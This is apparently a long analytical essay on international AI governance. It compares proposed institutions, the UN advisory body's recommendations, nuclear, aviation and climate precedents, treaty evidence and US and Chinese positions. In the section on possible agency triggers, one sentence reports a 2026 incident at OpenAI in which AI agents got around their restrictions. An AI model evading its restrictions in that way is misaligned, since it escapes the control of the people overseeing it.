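In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an essay for the *Yale Journal of International Affairs*, Nabil reproduces the four models as a table and considers which would suit the UN. He directs technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a think tank in Washington. He developed the essay from a letter he wrote to Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, before the first meeting of the UN's advisory body on AI. The four models may therefore have reached UN officials early, but the essay contains no evidence that anyone there used them.

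The August 2023 report on certifying states also builds on the paper, which it cites for its choice of comparisons. But the two documents share three authors, so this is better evidence of how those authors' work developed than of how others responded to the paper.

The Carnegie Endowment paper on overlapping institutions mentions the work only in passing. Five of its notes cite Ho's post announcing the 2023 paper, usually alongside other proposals, and the text never names the four institutions. One note lists the post among works that recommend a new UN-affiliated agency, although Ho and colleagues had left open whether governments needed new bodies.

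### From four models to seven

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos did the most to expand the four-model scheme. Their literature review, *International AI Institutions*, sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. It discusses all four institutions from the 2023 paper, but as individual proposals among many.

| Model in the review | What such a body does | Familiar example | Institution in the 2023 paper |
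|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes what experts know | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives governments a forum in which to agree on a response | G7, OECD | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states apply them | ICAO, FATF | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Inspects, licenses or bans | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
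| Stabilisation and emergency response | Gives early warning and coordinates the response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | Runs a shared research programme | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Supplies technology to those who lack it | Gavi | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The review splits the Governance Organization into two models, one for coordinating rules and one for enforcing them. The columns of the 2023 paper's table suggest the same split. Maas and Villalobos also repeat many of Ho and colleagues' doubts. For four of the seven models, they report criticisms that the 2023 paper had raised against its own institutions.

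The two models without a counterpart in the paper fill gaps in its proposals. Ho and colleagues wanted their scientific commission to build consensus, including on what to do about the risks. But a commission that avoids prescribing policy can't also host government negotiations over it. In climate policy, the IPCC reports on the science and governments negotiate at separate conferences.

The paper also proposes no body to coordinate the response to an emergency, though its Safety Project would study how to respond to accidents. If an AI agent that steals passwords were spreading through hospitals in a dozen countries, their governments would need to hear about it within hours from someone they trusted. The nearest precedent is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 to watch for dangers to the world's financial system. Another is Interpol's "red notice", an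 alert that goes to police forces around the world. The review's own objection is that such a body might act too slowly once a dangerous system was already in use. That is a reason not to rely on it alone, but a warning network would still be cheap and require little of its members.

The count of 49 proposals is poor evidence of how many experts want a new organisation, because the review deliberately looked only at proposals for new ones. It lists several alternatives to creating one. A large country can regulate in ways that affect others, for example through export controls, and governments can apply existing international law to AI or widen the mandates of existing organisations. Maas and Villalobos warn that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations may underestimate how much has changed since. States now tend to extend the institutions they have, and the United States increasingly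 prefers non-binding agreements to treaties.

### The case against a single agency

Nabil calls the 2023 paper a valuable starting point, but he thinks its four models pay too little attention to the differences between fields such as arms control, human rights and trade. In his examples, autonomous weapons are a matter for arms control, facial recognition threatens civil liberties, and poor countries' lack of AI is a problem of economic development. An agency responsible for all three would have no clear mandate, and its members would bring all their political disagreements to it.

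Even a narrow subject can divide the UN. In autumn 2023, five countries, including India and Russia, voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and eight abstained, including China, Israel and Turkey. The resolution was not binding and did little more than stress the need to address the problem. Nabil reasons that agreement on vaguer, long-term risks would be even harder.

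He would have the UN begin with expert working groups to identify where it has an advantage over other organisations. Existing agencies would then start their own AI programmes. The ITU could do more on technical standards, for example, and other agencies could help poorer countries assess risks and write voluntary guidelines. He would leave military questions until the UN had built up some expertise and reputation. A CERN-like laboratory, in his view, would work better as a project of technologically advanced countries or a consortium of companies and research institutions. He accepts that some problems may eventually need new bodies.

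Much of this is a persuasive reply to the politicians and executives who called for an "AI agency" in 2023 without saying what it would do. It is less persuasive against the Governance Organization, which would deal only with advanced, general-purpose AI and have a fairly definite job. Nabil himself thinks the four models can be useful within a single field, such as the laws of war.

His division by field also has a weakness, because no agency would be responsible for the models themselves. Existing agencies are well placed to govern particular uses of AI. The World Health Organization has begun to develop standards for AI in health, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and ICAO could do the same for aviation. But hospitals, airlines and criminals may all be using the same general-purpose model, and if it has a dangerous flaw, an agency that looks only at health or only at aviation will not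 find it. The UN's advisory body later observed that many UN organisations deal with AI, but that none covers it as a whole because their mandates are specific. Governments could sensibly leave the uses of AI to existing agencies, but they would still need somebody to examine the models.

### Why overlapping institutions might work

The Carnegie Endowment paper reaches a conclusion similar to Nabil's through a different argument. It argues that AI will probably end up with a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. Climate policy already works this way, through a framework treaty, a separate agreement on the ozone layer, the IPCC, several funds, the World Bank's climate programmes, G20 meetings and a coalition of large cities.

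The paper gives three reasons why several overlapping bodies would suit AI. Different institutions can work on different problems at the same time, so research on risks need not wait for an agreement on military uses. Membership can also vary. All countries might belong to a body that spreads the benefits of AI, while a few like-minded ones cooperate on sensitive matters, and companies could be formal members where their knowledge is essential. Finally, countries can begin with declarations and voluntary codes instead of spending years on a treaty that the US Senate might never ratify.

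The paper, published in March 2024, predicted that a scientific body would come first, common standards would take longer, benefit sharing would be contentious, and agreement on security would be hardest. Events since then have mostly matched this forecast. The UN now has a scientific panel, but the network of testing institutes published its first guidance only in July 2026, the UN's global fund is still a proposal, and no inspectorate exists.

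A system of overlapping bodies can also survive the loss of an important member from one of them. The United States opposed the UN panel but still belongs to the testing network. If one agency had done both jobs, the same objection might have led the United States to leave both efforts.

Some bodies in a regime complex can be strong. The G7 founded FATF as a small club, for example, but the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards, and private banks tend to do less business with countries on its blacklist. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that a similar body could rate countries' AI rules, and cites the plan for jurisdictional certification. So a government could favour both a regime complex and something like the IAIO, as long as the IAIO did not try to do everything.

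### Gaps, duplication and weak forums

The usual objection is that overlapping institutions leave some problems to nobody and others to several bodies, and that governments can choose whichever body has the weakest requirements. The Carnegie Endowment paper concedes all of this, and cites cyberspace as a warning of how fragmented governance can become when major powers disagree.

The gaps are easiest to see in which countries take part. The UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the declarations from the first two AI safety summits. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none. People in those 118 countries use many of the same models,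 but their governments had no part in writing the principles.

Duplication is clearest in technical standards. By the UN report's count, the main international standards organisations had adopted three AI standards by 2018 and 117 by mid-2024. The organisations had no agreed definitions of basic terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "transparency". A system could therefore meet one organisation's safety standard and fail another's, and a customer would have trouble telling which result mattered.

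Forum shopping, in which a government picks the institution that suits it best, could do more damage. Suppose one group of countries requires independent tests before a company releases a powerful model, while another asks only that the company publish a description of its own safety work. A government whose companies dislike outside testing joins the second group and can truthfully say its companies follow an international code. If foreign customers see no difference, companies in the first group pay for testing that gives them no commercial advantage, and they will press their governments to relax the rules.

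This outcome depends on buyers treating the two codes as equal. If the first group includes several large markets and admits only models that have passed independent tests, the weaker code loses most of its appeal. A regime complex can therefore keep high standards if some of its members control access to something valuable and agree on which rules count. Otherwise, adding forums will probably weaken the rules.

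The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends that countries negotiate shared principles early and include rivals where they can, and it approves of Britain's decision to invite China to the 2023 summit. Both steps might reduce the confusion between institutions, but they would do less to prevent forum shopping, since governments that sign the same principles can still disagree about how strictly to apply them.

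However, a single agency would not necessarily be stricter. If it admitted every country and needed their consent, its rules might be only as demanding as the most reluctant of its important members would accept. Governments could not then turn to a body with weaker rules, but only because the agency's own rules would already be weak enough to satisfy that member.

### What the UN's advisory body recommended

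In October 2023, four months after speaking in favour of an AI agency, Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries. Its terms of reference allowed it to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

Its interim report came out on 21 December 2023. The UN (2023) press release spoke of tasks for "a potential institution", but the UN advisory body itself wrote that either individual institutions or a network could perform them. It listed seven functions, roughly from the least to the most demanding of governments:

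- Assess regularly where AI is heading and what its effects may be.
- Make different countries' rules work together and base them on international norms.
- Develop and harmonise standards and methods for managing risk.
- Help people develop and use AI for economic and social benefit, for example through rules on liability and on testing across borders.
- Share talent, computing power and data in support of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030.
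- Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
- Hold states and companies to agreed norms, which might have to be legally binding.

Most items on this list have counterparts among Ho and colleagues' eight functions. The list adds emergency response, as Maas and Villalobos had, and has no clear place for safety research or for control of inputs such as chips. The interim report does propose joint research and development, but to benefit people who lack AI tools and expertise.

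The UN advisory body also estimated that scientific assessment would take six to twelve months to set up, standard-setting one to two years, and monitoring and verification three years. These estimates proved optimistic, as the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel almost 26 months after the interim report, and in November 2026 Guterres was still asking governments for common methods to verify AI's risks.

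The final report, in September 2024, turned the functions into seven recommendations.

| Recommendation | Main job | Closest institution in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Publish an annual report and shorter studies | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Policy dialogue | Bring governments and others together twice a year to compare rules and discuss incidents | None |
| Standards exchange | Keep a register of definitions and standards, and find gaps | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part |
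| Capacity development network | Link centres that offer training, computing power and data | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Global fund | Pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Data framework | Draft principles and model contracts for the use of training data | None |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | Support the other six and coordinate the UN's work | None |

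The recommendations focus more on learning and access than on control. The standards exchange would compare standards but not set them, and none of the recommendations provides for inspections. They also include no counterpart to the AI Safety Project. The "distributed-CERN" suggested in the UN report is a network that would give more countries access to AI tools and expertise, which is closer to the Collaborative's role.

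The advisory body proposed the AI office to deal with overlapping institutions. It would be small, report to the Secretary-General, and act as the "glue" between initiatives inside and outside the UN. One office could also support several new bodies more cheaply than separate secretariats could. But the office would have no authority over the OECD or the G7, so it could only point out where they duplicate each other's work, and it could not stop a government from choosing a weaker forum.

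### Whether the advisory body drew on the 2023 paper

Like Ho and colleagues, the advisory body wanted to decide on functions before choosing institutions. Its final report also discusses many of the organisations they used as models, including the IPCC, the IAEA and Gavi.

None of this shows that the UN borrowed from the paper. The UN interim report credits its detailed list of tasks to a survey of existing research and a comparison of nine current initiatives, without naming the researchers. The final report does not cite the 2023 paper when it discusses an AI agency and the lessons from past institutions. The comparisons were widely known by then, since Guterres had named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC in July 2023. The UN report also uses the term "regime complex", but this doesn't prove that the UN borrowed from the Carnegie Endowment either, because political scientists had applied the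 term to climate policy as early as 2011.

James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired the advisory body, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft was a member. Some members had very likely read a well-known paper from Google DeepMind, but the documents do not confirm this.

Microsoft's 2024 volume on global governance also concluded that an institution's functions matter more than the choice of analogy, and the UN report advises against focusing too heavily on which existing institution would suit AI best. Most people who studied the question seriously seem to have moved away from the slogans of spring 2023, though it is impossible to say how much the paper contributed to this.

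### An agency, but not yet

The UN advisory body did not recommend the agency that Guterres had favoured. After more than 40 consultations with governments and other groups, it concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It also found little support among member states for "an expensive new organization". Some of those it consulted wanted an institution with "muscle and teeth", while others pointed out that such powers would first need treaty obligations. That is a sound practical objection, because inspectors need agreed rules to inspect against.

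The final report leaves open the possibility of an agency later, if the risks become more serious and more concentrated. The agency would set safety standards, monitor systems that might threaten international peace, investigate incidents, verify that states meet their obligations, coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses. Its mandate would be broader than the Governance Organization's because it would include emergencies and threats to peace.

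The UN report suggests three developments that might justify starting work on it:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI that people cannot control or contain;
- the use of AI systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state;
- signs of "superintelligence".

These conditions are too vague to trigger anything on their own. One government could reasonably argue that the 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents got around their restrictions, meets the first condition, while another could reply that the companies contained it and that better security would have prevented it.

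The advisory body did not assign anyone to settle such a dispute. It suggested that the scientific panel commission research on the question, and left any decision to member states. But the panel that the General Assembly later created may not prescribe policy, so it can describe a danger but cannot recommend an agency to deal with it. The UN report warns that AI systems are so fast and opaque that governments may act too late if they wait until the danger is clear.

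## Whether lessons from nuclear, aviation and climate bodies carry over to AI

Like nearly every earlier proposal, the agency that the UN advisory body left for later draws on organisations in other fields. The usual argument is that an organisation did a job in its own field, AI needs the same job done, and so a similar organisation could do it. One such argument is that ICAO audits national aviation regulators and flying has become much safer, so an international body should audit national AI regulators, which also need to be competent.

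ICAO's example shows that a similar body would work for AI only if ICAO helped make flying safer, the conditions that let it work also exist for AI, and similar bodies have not mostly failed elsewhere. The precedent alone shows that governments once accepted such an arrangement, which is enough for the "idealized models" of the 2023 paper.

### What a precedent has to show

It is hard to tell whether an institution changes how countries behave, because the countries that join are often the ones that would have behaved well anyway. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) ran a test that they compare to a placebo test in medicine. They took 94 statistical analyses from 16 studies of subjects that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy, and added membership of the World Trade Organization (WTO) or its predecessor, GATT, as a possible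 cause. At the threshold they used, chance alone would have produced nine or ten statistically significant effects of membership. They found over three times as many, in about 34% of the analyses. Membership of a convention on trade in endangered species also appeared to cut infant mortality by 8.1%.

The same problem affects the evidence for ICAO. A country with a competent regulator will probably pass its audit and have safe airlines, whether or not the audit changed anything. Trager and colleagues pointed to the fall in accidents between 1944 and 2019, but ICAO began regular, mandatory audits only in January 1999, according to its *USOAP Background and Evolution*. The audits, which are the part that the IAIO would copy, therefore cannot explain any improvement in the first 54 years, though ICAO's standards may have helped.

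Failures are easy to overlook because people looking for a model tend to start with organisations that still exist. If governments had set up ten inspectorates and nine had collapsed, a list of today's inspectorates would include only the survivor. Nearly all the precedents that Ho and colleagues name are working organisations. The main exception is the Atomic Development Authority, which governments never created.

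### How the fields compare

| | Nuclear technology | Aviation | Climate science | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the body controls or studies | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that process them | National oversight of aircraft, crews and airlines | Published research; the IPCC controls nothing | Possibly chips, data centres and models |
| Who owns it | States at first, later companies as well | Private and state-owned airlines | Mostly universities and public institutes | Mostly private companies |
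| How anyone detects a breach | Inspectors compare a country's declarations with what they find | Auditors examine national regulators | The IPCC sets no rules to breach | Companies and national institutes test models; nobody inspects internationally |
| What punishes a breach | The UN Security Council may impose sanctions | Other states may refuse flights | Nothing | National law, where it exists |
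| How long the body took to gain its powers | 13 years to compulsory inspections under the NPT, 40 to the stronger rules of 1997 | 54 years to mandatory audits | It has advised governments since 1988 and has no other powers | No international body has such powers |

The last row should worry anyone who expects a new AI agency to have strong powers soon. The IAEA gained its powers in steps. The dates below come from PNNL's *Legal Foundations of Safeguards*, part of an American national laboratory's training course, from a tutorial by the nonprofit NTI, and from the IAEA itself:

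- July 1957: The agency's founding statute comes into force.
- 1961: Its board approves the first inspection rules, which cover small reactors.
- 1965 to 1968: The agency develops a revised set of rules.
- 1970: The NPT comes into force, and members without nuclear weapons must accept comprehensive inspections.
- May 1997: The board approves a model protocol that strengthens inspections.
- December 1999: The board has approved 46 protocols based on the model.

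The 1997 protocol helps inspectors find undeclared activities by giving them more information and access, as PNNL explains. It came after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme and North Korea's refusal to cooperate showed that checking declared material was not enough.

ICAO was slower still. In 1992 its assembly noted that some countries might be struggling to supervise their airlines, and the first stage of an audit programme followed in 1996, according to ICAO's *The Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. Audits were voluntary at first. Under the later mandatory programme, every member had to sign an identical memorandum, and ICAO was to audit them all within three years, according to *Evolution from voluntary assessment to mandatory audits*. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported at the time that the programme gave ICAO its first "enforcement" powers.

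Backovsky and Bryson argue in *Going Nuclear?* that an AI agency should be founded quickly, because the IAEA succeeded largely by having years to build up expertise and legitimacy before the NPT gave it a bigger job. But the IAEA also owed its powers partly to alarming events. China's first nuclear test in 1964 added to the alarm that led to the NPT, and the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret weapons program helped produce the 1997 Additional Protocol. An AI agency founded now might therefore stay weak until something went badly wrong, but governments would then have trained staff to turn to. The national testing institutes could provide some of the same preparation without a new agency.

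### A climate panel for AI that disappointed

Governments tried the IPCC model in AI before the UN created its scientific panel. Canada and France proposed the Global Partnership on AI in 2017, and it started work in 2020. According to Backovsky and Bryson, people apparently expected an AI version of the IPCC at first. But the Trump administration insisted that the partnership should not develop "high-level AI norms or policy", and its steering committee took this to exclude AI governance. In most countries, the experts had little contact with the governments that had nominated them. They chose their own projects and wrote reports that no one had specifically requested.

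Joanna Bryson was one of those experts and is plainly frustrated, but her account suggests that a panel of good scientists is not enough if governments have no stake in its work. The UN panel has a clearer task than the partnership had, but it also doesn't give governments the stake that the IPCC gives them through line-by-line approval.

Backovsky and Bryson argue that AI is much harder than the weather to study separately from its governance. A finding about a model may be out of date as soon as its developer retrains it, whereas a climate scientist's estimate of how the atmosphere responds to carbon dioxide will not become obsolete because an oil company changes its product.

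### The best case for the nuclear comparison

Backovsky and Bryson make the strongest case for using the IAEA as a model. They call the agency and the non-proliferation system one of the most successful examples of governing a new technology internationally. The IAEA covers medicine and agriculture as well as power and weapons, and it audits both private and public installations. It also combines technical and political work in one organisation, which no AI body yet does.

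The International Atomic Energy Agency has been independent enough to contradict its most powerful member. In 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that its inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The United States claimed otherwise and invaded anyway. An independent inspectorate can make it harder for a government to mislead others about a rival, but it cannot force a powerful government to act on the findings.

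Backovsky and Bryson acknowledge that the system depended on American leadership. If much of the IAEA's success came from American pressure and money, a copy of the agency without either would probably achieve less.

### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

The most common objection is that inspectors can control uranium but not software. Nabil points out that nuclear energy needs reactors and fissile material, while AI developers are often limited by digital inputs that are easier to obtain, such as data and algorithms. He concludes that many more people can enter AI development.

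This is true of someone who adapts an existing model, but much less so of a company that trains a new one at the frontier, because that company needs the scarce chips and large data centres that Belfield's agency would monitor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses work by Sastry and others that recommends controlling chips for this reason. Sastry and colleagues accept that the comparison with uranium has limits. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to the release of a trained model's weights. A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb, can also be copied any number of times. The nuclear comparison therefore works reasonably well until training ends and badly afterwards.

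Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a GovAI study of nuclear diplomacy in the 1940s, note that states controlled and paid for early nuclear technology, while private companies lead in AI. Nabil thinks this makes an agency like the IAEA much less suitable for AI. But international rules can work in industries with many private companies, as they do in aviation, and the IAEA already visits private sites. Private ownership mainly makes agreements more expensive and slower to carry out, because a government can order its own laboratory to stop but has to pass a law to stop a company. More businesses would also lose from strict limits now, because AI already earns money across the economy, whereas nuclear energy's commercial value was unclear in the 1940s.

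Nabil gives most weight to disagreement about AI's potential harm. China, Russia and the United States tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is bad for international security, but experts still dispute whether AI threatens humanity's survival. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments negotiated over atomic bombs after the world had seen what they did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and there may be no equally clear warning about AI.

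The history of the 1940s makes this difference look less decisive. Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive power or an arms race, and most American officials expected to stay ahead in one. Knowing about Hiroshima did not stop either government from building more bombs. Hatz cites Boudreaux's argument that the NPT became possible only later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. If so, an agreement on AI depends less on settling the scientific debate than on the leading states coming to want the same restrictions.

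Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference that may matter more for attempts to limit AI. Once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, more weapons bring it little advantage, so it can accept a cap without feeling much weaker. Nobody has yet identified a comparable level of AI capability beyond which further gains stop being useful.

### What the analogy is good for

Hatz reviews 43 works, including the 2023 paper, that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main finding is that much of this literature does not depend on the two fields being closely alike. Researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from past mistakes, and use the bold plans of the 1940s to show that governments can take radical ideas seriously. They can also learn from a policy that worked for nuclear technology but would fail for AI.

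The review covers only works that engage closely with nuclear history and make recommendations for AI. Writers who consider the comparison useless are less likely to do either, so the 43 works probably give a favourable impression of it. The uses of the comparison that Hatz defends do not support the inference that an institution will work for AI because it worked in another field. Hatz accepts that the fields would have to be much more alike to support that inference. Most of the works that examine an "IAEA for AI" stress the model's limitations, including the agency's difficulties with enforcement.

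### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the most dangerous nuclear facilities. The proposed authority is the nearest precedent for the Frontier AI Collaborative. Zaidi and Dafoe studied how the proposal arose and why it failed.

The idea came from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, prepared for the State Department in March 1946 by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The group believed that inspections would not be enough. It wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and refineries and to be the only organisation allowed to do work with military uses. Under the plan, countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for bombs, but no such treatment exists.

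The authority would spread its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement broke down and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would gain a decisive advantage. The United States would hand over its bombs after a series of stages.

Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan at the UN, changed it considerably. The original report had relied on transparency and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift punishment of violators, possibly including atomic attack, and no Security Council veto on atomic matters. He left mining and refining to private companies. He also wanted a survey of Soviet resources as the first step, which would have let the Americans walk away with the results before giving up anything of similar value.

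The Soviet Union replied with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect. This would have disarmed only the United States, since no other country had any. In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was in effect a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had committed himself to a Soviet bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Many American officials wanted to keep the bomb to defend Europe and put pressure on the Soviet Union, and they expected their monopoly to last for many years. Relations were deteriorating over Poland, Germany and Iran. Baruch made matters worse by focusing on the veto, which would have mattered little once a country had broken the treaty,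 because the others could then have acted without the UN. But Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan.

The hardest problem was the trade-off between transparency and security. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where to attack Soviet facilities. The order of the stages created a similar problem, because whichever side acted first would be vulnerable until the other followed.

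The failure of the Baruch Plan is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise, and historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. It is also a limited precedent, because some of its causes, such as Stalin's personality and the quarrels of 1946, have little bearing on AI and may not recur. The trade-off between transparency and security is more likely to recur, because it comes from inspection itself. A country that revealed all its data centres would also give a rival a list of targets for cyberattacks or sabotage.

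Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that equal military power might have made a bargain easier in the 1940s. This seems to conflict with Stafford and Trager's model, in which a laggard close behind the leader prefers to race. But their deal requires one side to stop competing, while equal powers may be able to accept the same limit. If American and Chinese AI systems remain close in ability, equal limits look more promising than a deal that requires one side to stop.

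For the Frontier AI Collaborative, the episode shows that a powerful government can officially propose international ownership of a dangerous technology. It provides no evidence that such ownership works, because the authority was never created. Eleven years later, governments founded the IAEA, which had a much smaller job. Studying only the IAEA therefore leaves out the more ambitious attempt that failed before it.

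### What the record of treaties shows

In a larger test of precedents, published in 2022 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues collected the existing statistical research on whether treaties achieve their aims. Hoffman writes in a summary for Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 evaluations. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine in a single analysis, which covered 53 treaties, according to *Do International Treaties Work?*, a Nautilus interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

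The researchers converted the different results to a common statistical scale and compared six policy areas. Their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that, before seeing the results, they had planned to compare policy areas and enforcement mechanisms.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties had no measurable effect as groups. Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, and effects were larger around the time of signing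 than later.

These findings are discouraging for several AI proposals. Some rely on monitoring without penalties, which is a form of oversight, or on voluntary company reports, which are a form of transparency. The IMO, one of the models for the IAIO, works in a policy area where treaties had no measurable effect overall, though this does not show that its own rules fail. But the study covers a tiny share of the more than 250,000 existing treaties, and researchers may not have chosen typical ones.

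The success of trade treaties does not show that certification backed by trade would succeed. Trade treaties mostly aim to increase trade, which benefits their members directly. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, an analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, finds that on average the WTO does increase it. The IAIO would instead aim to make AI safer and would restrict trade as a punishment, so it belongs with the safety and security treaties that had little effect unless they included enforcement.

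The finding on enforcement therefore matters more for the IAIO, and it supports the stronger version of the proposal. Nautilus describes enforcement as the possibility of a specific penalty from a court, committee or other legal authority. Losing a certificate for trading with violators would be such a penalty. The weaker version, which relies on published verdicts, is closer to the transparency measures that made no difference.

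The problem that Chaudoin and colleagues identified weakens this evidence. Governments may accept penalties mostly in treaties they already intend to keep, in which case enforcement would seem to work even if it changed nothing. The same bias usually makes treaties look better than they are, so the poor results elsewhere are more striking.

The study also could not include treaties that governments never agreed to, so its data omit the Baruch Plan, with its threat of certain punishment. Compulsory trade penalties would probably make certification more effective among the countries that accepted it, but would also give governments that expected to fail an audit a good reason not to sign.

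## Whether the leading AI states would join

A government that expects to fail an audit can refuse to sign. A refusal by the United States or China would matter most, because the two countries hold about 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to the UN panel. Ho and colleagues think it may be especially important for governance to cover the countries whose companies develop the most advanced AI.

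### What might persuade a government to join

The 2023 paper suggests four reasons to join an Advanced AI Governance Organization. A government may agree with the others about the risks. It may want money and technical help to apply the standards. It may want access to advanced AI or computing power, which a few countries could withhold from non-members because they host most of the cloud-computing industry and the chip supply chain. Its companies may also lose foreign customers if it stays out and members restrict imports from uncertified countries.

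These incentives would work much better on Ghana or Chile than on the United States or China. A government without frontier developers gives up little by accepting rules for them, and it may badly want the help. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, while most other groups put safety first. But the United States already has the chips and the models, and its market is so large that a threat to cut off trade would carry little weight. China would like more of the best chips, but the American government would have to agree to supply them.

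The main reasons left for the two leading states to join are agreement about the risks and the wish to stop each other from doing something dangerous.

### Why it might refuse

A government may decide not to join because it fears that its rivals will cheat in secret or that inspectors will expose its own secrets. Suppose the United States and China agreed to train no model above a certain size for a year. If one secretly trained a larger model, the other might not find out until the model was in use, and would have lost a year in which it could have trained one too. The 2023 paper suggests that confidentiality rules could make inspectors somewhat easier to accept.

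The other reason to refuse is competitive advantage, and the race is close. The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model scored 1,503 on a chatbot ranking and the best Chinese model scored 1,464. At that gap, the American model would win about 55% of direct comparisons. With the lead so small, either government could believe that a few months of restraint would decide who was ahead. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem.

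Ho and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agreement to manage smaller rivalries might be feasible even if one between the major powers is not. For example, two neighbouring countries could let each other check that neither was using AI to prepare cyberattacks. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would do nothing about the companies that build the most capable models.

### A small club or a body for everyone

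A small group can usually agree faster. If each country independently had a 99% chance of accepting an inspection rule, ten countries would all accept it about 90% of the time, but 193 countries only about 14% of the time. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because governments influence each other and a UN body can vote instead of waiting for unanimity. But each additional government whose consent is needed can hold out for a concession.

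As with the IAIO, leaving countries out at the start to move faster may make them harder to recruit later. Ho and colleagues therefore prefer broad membership where long-term consensus matters, but they do not know what process would be both legitimate and effective.

Their paper mentions two kinds of small group, a club of allies and a club of the frontier states, and the difference between them matters more than the number of members. Allies can trust each other with secrets, but their club wouldn't let them see what a rival outside it is doing. A club of the frontier states would cover most of the dangerous development with very few members, but those members distrust each other most. The United States and China have each begun to build a club of partners, and have also started much more limited talks with each other.

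### The American position

The Trump administration has opposed giving international bodies authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by such bodies to control AI centrally. The United States later voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel. A year after his first speech, Kratsios warned the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

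US domestic policy also suggests that the administration would be reluctant to join. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release, according to Brookings. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The administration could hardly promise foreign inspectors access that its own officials get only when a company agrees. However, it can compel companies when it wants to, and that same month it used export controls to block two Anthropic models.

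The United States cooperates in groups it leads. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths, and by the end of June 2026 the group's non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including Germany and the European Union. The department also plans a pilot project with Panama's ports and customs authorities to verify the origin of shipments, including chips. These checks could eventually help officials trace smuggled chips, which an inspectorate would need to do, but the project is meant to speed up trade.

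### China's organisation

China is building a more formal institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that it will be based in Shanghai and lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) also lists Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Seven more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

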